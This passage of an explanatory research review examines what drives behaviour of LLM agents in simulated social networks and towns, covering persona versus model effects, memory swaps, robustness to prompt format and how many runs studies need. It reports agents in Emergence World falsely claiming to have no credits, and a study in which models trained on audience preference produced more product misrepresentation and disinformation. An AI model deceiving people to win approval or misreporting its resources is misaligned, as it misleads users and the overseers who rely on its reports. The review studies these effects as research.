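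The evidence that persona accounts for only a small share is firmer. When the researchers used part of the data to predict the rest, persona predicted comments poorly in three-model networks and did worse than guessing the average in four-model networks. The agents' writing did reflect their personas, since a classifier could pick the right persona out of 43 from a single text 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent by chance. However, most Moltbook profiles describe some kind of AI assistant, so these personas probably differed less from one another than a mild Nora would from a vindictive one.

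All these shares concern attention received. The researchers did not measure toxicity, manipulation or fabrication, and the phrases most typical of gpt-oss were technical ones such as "audit trail". Once they accounted for the style and length of posts, the model and the persona each explained at most another 1 per cent of the variation, so other agents were evidently responding to what they read. An insult might attract replies or put readers off, so the shares for toxicity could be very different.

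### Studies in which the persona matters more

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, an experiment on the real Moltbook. They ran 13 agents there for a week, changing the personality, the model or the operating rules one at a time. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the personalities but only from 92 to 216 across the models. An agent called Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent.

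Measuring length favors the persona as an explanation here, because the tersest agent had instructions to speak rarely. The study had only one agent per condition and ran all the special personalities on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can't show whether Contrarian would have been equally argumentative on Claude.

*Consistent but Biased* provides stronger evidence that a persona can outweigh the model. In it, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal cord disease and the chair made the decision. They generated the medical evidence once and replayed it word for word, changing only the prompts of the chair and deputy. An autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 93 per cent of runs and an avoidant one in 2 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a chair without a persona. On half of the cases, changing the model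 behind the chair and deputy moved these rates by only 3 to 20 percentage points.

Much of the autocratic chair's haste was obedience, because its prompt included a rule to decide quickly. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of each persona that described only character traits, such as anxiety or a need to be right. The autocratic persona kept 57 per cent of its effect and the avoidant one 76 per cent. Traits alone made chairs hasty or hesitant, but the more serious failings, such as ignoring warning signs, dropping backup plans and pushing the decision onto the family, appeared only when the prompt contained rules of conduct.

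These results are compatible with the small share attributed to personas in the mixed networks. Wilson and Bai and their colleagues chose sharply different personas and measured behavior close to what the prompts described, whereas the comments an agent receives depend on other agents.

### New questions and new wording

Zhou and colleagues found that their measurements of persona effects carried over poorly between models, but somewhat better to new questions put to the same model. For each persona attribute, they calculated a factor for how much post-training had strengthened or weakened its effect on answers to 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. They used these factors to predict answers to 45 new questions of the same kinds. In six of seven pairs of models, using a separate factor for each attribute gave better predictions than using a single factor for all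 of them.

The improvement was small, with the typical prediction error falling by about 4 per cent in the clearest case, OLMo-3. The method also needed the untrained model's answers to the new questions, so earlier measurements alone would not have been enough. Replacing the examples in a prompt often left the measurements useful, but rewording the prompt did not. An effect on survey-style choices is therefore weak evidence of whether the same persona would rob a neighbor.

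### Swapping memories

An agent's memory holds part of its surroundings, and researchers can swap memories between agents just as they swap personas. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of 50 agents with ordinary personas, who could post publicly, send private messages or join groups. In a separate world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave copies of 20 ordinary agents either the authoritarian agent's persona or its memory, and asked the copies a set of personality questions.

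Either exchange moved the ordinary agent about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian one, and memory had a slightly larger effect. The two effects add up to more than 100 per cent, so they can't be separate shares of one total. They probably overlap because agents write their own memories, and an authoritarian agent's notes would reflect its personality.

Swapping agents' memories also changed what they did. The authoritarian agent had stopped communicating by the end of its simulated world. When an ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history, it took no actions on the platforms for 24 hours, while an unchanged copy took 49 actions. In the reverse swap, the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agent's history took only four actions, so the more active history did not fully restore its activity.

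All 20 exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent and the same model, and a history that ends in silence may be unusually easy to continue. Still, the results suggest that giving an agent a mild card in place of a hostile one might not end a feud it remembers. The same method could test why Kade turned on Flora in Emergence World's mixed town. Researchers could give the peaceful Kade from the Claude town the memory of its home burning down, without changing its card or model.

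### Training to win an audience

Dishonesty can also come from a reward, without a dishonest character in the prompt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In the version below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A judge model counted the percentage of messages with each kind of misconduct:

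| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behavior | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention, and another raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's social posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, although its posts became more popular with the audience.

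The reward may not explain all of the increase. With a simpler training method, Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points, but the share of its sales pitches that misrepresented products rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Training on any set of the model's own messages might have caused some of this rise. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages, instead of the winning ones, would show how much of it came from training on the messages the audience preferred.

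This mechanism matters most if companies train models on votes or engagement. Agents in the towns and networks described so far were not retrained during a run, so this mechanism cannot explain how they changed from one day to the next. A reward in the prompt might still affect them, as when agents in Emergence World falsely claimed to have no credits. Researchers could separate the reward's influence from the persona card's by running the same personas and models with and without a reward.

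### Small choices that reverse a result

Even with a crossed design, researchers can mistake an effect of incidental formatting for an effect of the persona. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same strategic persona as plain prose, as a descriptive list and as a table. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same choice between cooperation and betrayal as split or steal, and ran each version 30 times.

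With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the prose. The largest gap between formats was similar in Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), smaller in Gemini 2.5 Flash (36) and negligible in DeepSeek V3.2 (1). A researcher who used only one format might therefore describe GPT-5.2's agents as cooperative or selfish depending on which one they chose. The models probably also recognized this famous game, as may have happened in the prison study.

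A similar reversal occurred in Roytburg and Ippolito's mixed networks. In a three-model test, gpt-oss received 27 per cent more comments than expected by chance when posting was limited. Without the limit, GLM-4 flooded the feed, and gpt-oss received 52 per cent fewer comments than expected. The result with the limit reflects the appeal of a post, whereas the result without it reflects success on a platform where agents can post as much as they like.

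Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that what looks like social behavior often comes from the simulation's design. The order in which agents act, the posts they see and the platform's rules can all determine the outcome. A believable conversation does not show that the agents reached their decisions as people would, so a simulation can look realistic and still lead to wrong conclusions about a policy.

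### Replies from defenders of simulations

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, acknowledge many of the faults, including stereotyped personas and excessive agreeableness, but consider them solvable. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative US samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in treatment effects after a correction for measurement error. They recommend simulations for pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive.

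That record is impressive, but it comes from predicting how people respond to a survey or treatment. Agents in a simulated town also respond to each other, so an early error can spread. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position: simulations are mainly useful for finding patterns and generating hypotheses, and researchers should limit their claims accordingly.

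Ye and colleagues accept one possible defense of simulations, that every empirical method is sensitive to its design. But they argue that simulation research needs its own routine checks for this, as other fields already have. They ask for modest checks when researchers use a simulation only to suggest a hypothesis, and much stricter ones when they use it to support a policy. Their own results are partly reassuring, since changing the format of the agents' memory had little effect.

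Alisch and colleagues ran their simulated society ten times from the same starting point. Across these runs, 32 of 37 measures of the society were stable, and some pairs of agents repeatedly formed lasting contacts, so the results of a single run are not pure chance. They may still depend on the design, because every run used the same prompts, and the recurring pairs did not reappear when the researchers ran the same personas on Llama 4 Scout.

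### How many runs, and which controls

A standard rule gives the approximate number of runs needed for each condition:

*n = 16 × (s / d)²*

Here *s* is the standard deviation between identical runs, and *d* is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If *s* is 10 points for toxicity, detecting a 10-point effect takes 16 runs per condition and detecting a 5-point effect takes 64. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models in a persona's effect takes twice as many runs as detecting a 10-point effect in one model, with 32 for each of the four combinations of persona and model, or 128 in total.

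These are numbers of whole runs, not of individual agents. Very large effects need fewer runs. If a persona's effect differed between two models by three standard deviations, the rule would give only about four runs per cell, though it underestimates the number needed when samples are this small. Detecting rare patterns can take more runs. With five worlds instead of ten, Alisch and colleagues could no longer detect the recurring pairs.

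Agreement between runs is not enough either. A chair that chooses immediate surgery 93 per cent of the time, regardless of the patient, will choose it in all three runs with probability 0.93³, or 80 per cent. In the hospital study, the autocratic and avoidant personas raised full agreement from 50 per cent of cases to 85–90 per cent, but chance alone would have produced 81–86 per cent.

More runs can't correct a misleading prompt, because they only measure its effect more precisely. For a claim that a hostile card made a town violent, the most useful controls would be:

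- a neutral card of the same length and a run with no card, both on every model tested
- several wordings and layouts of each card
- the same agent among neutral neighbors
- the same town without the reward that might explain the behavior

Testing every combination would take many runs. Picking a version of the card at random for each run is a way to deal with wording that takes fewer. The results will vary more, so *s* will be larger, but an effect that remains does not depend on one layout.

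Shorter runs would save money but would work only for some questions. Many one-day runs could test whether the Grok town's cards caused its violence, but a study of deception in the Claude town would need runs of at least ten days.
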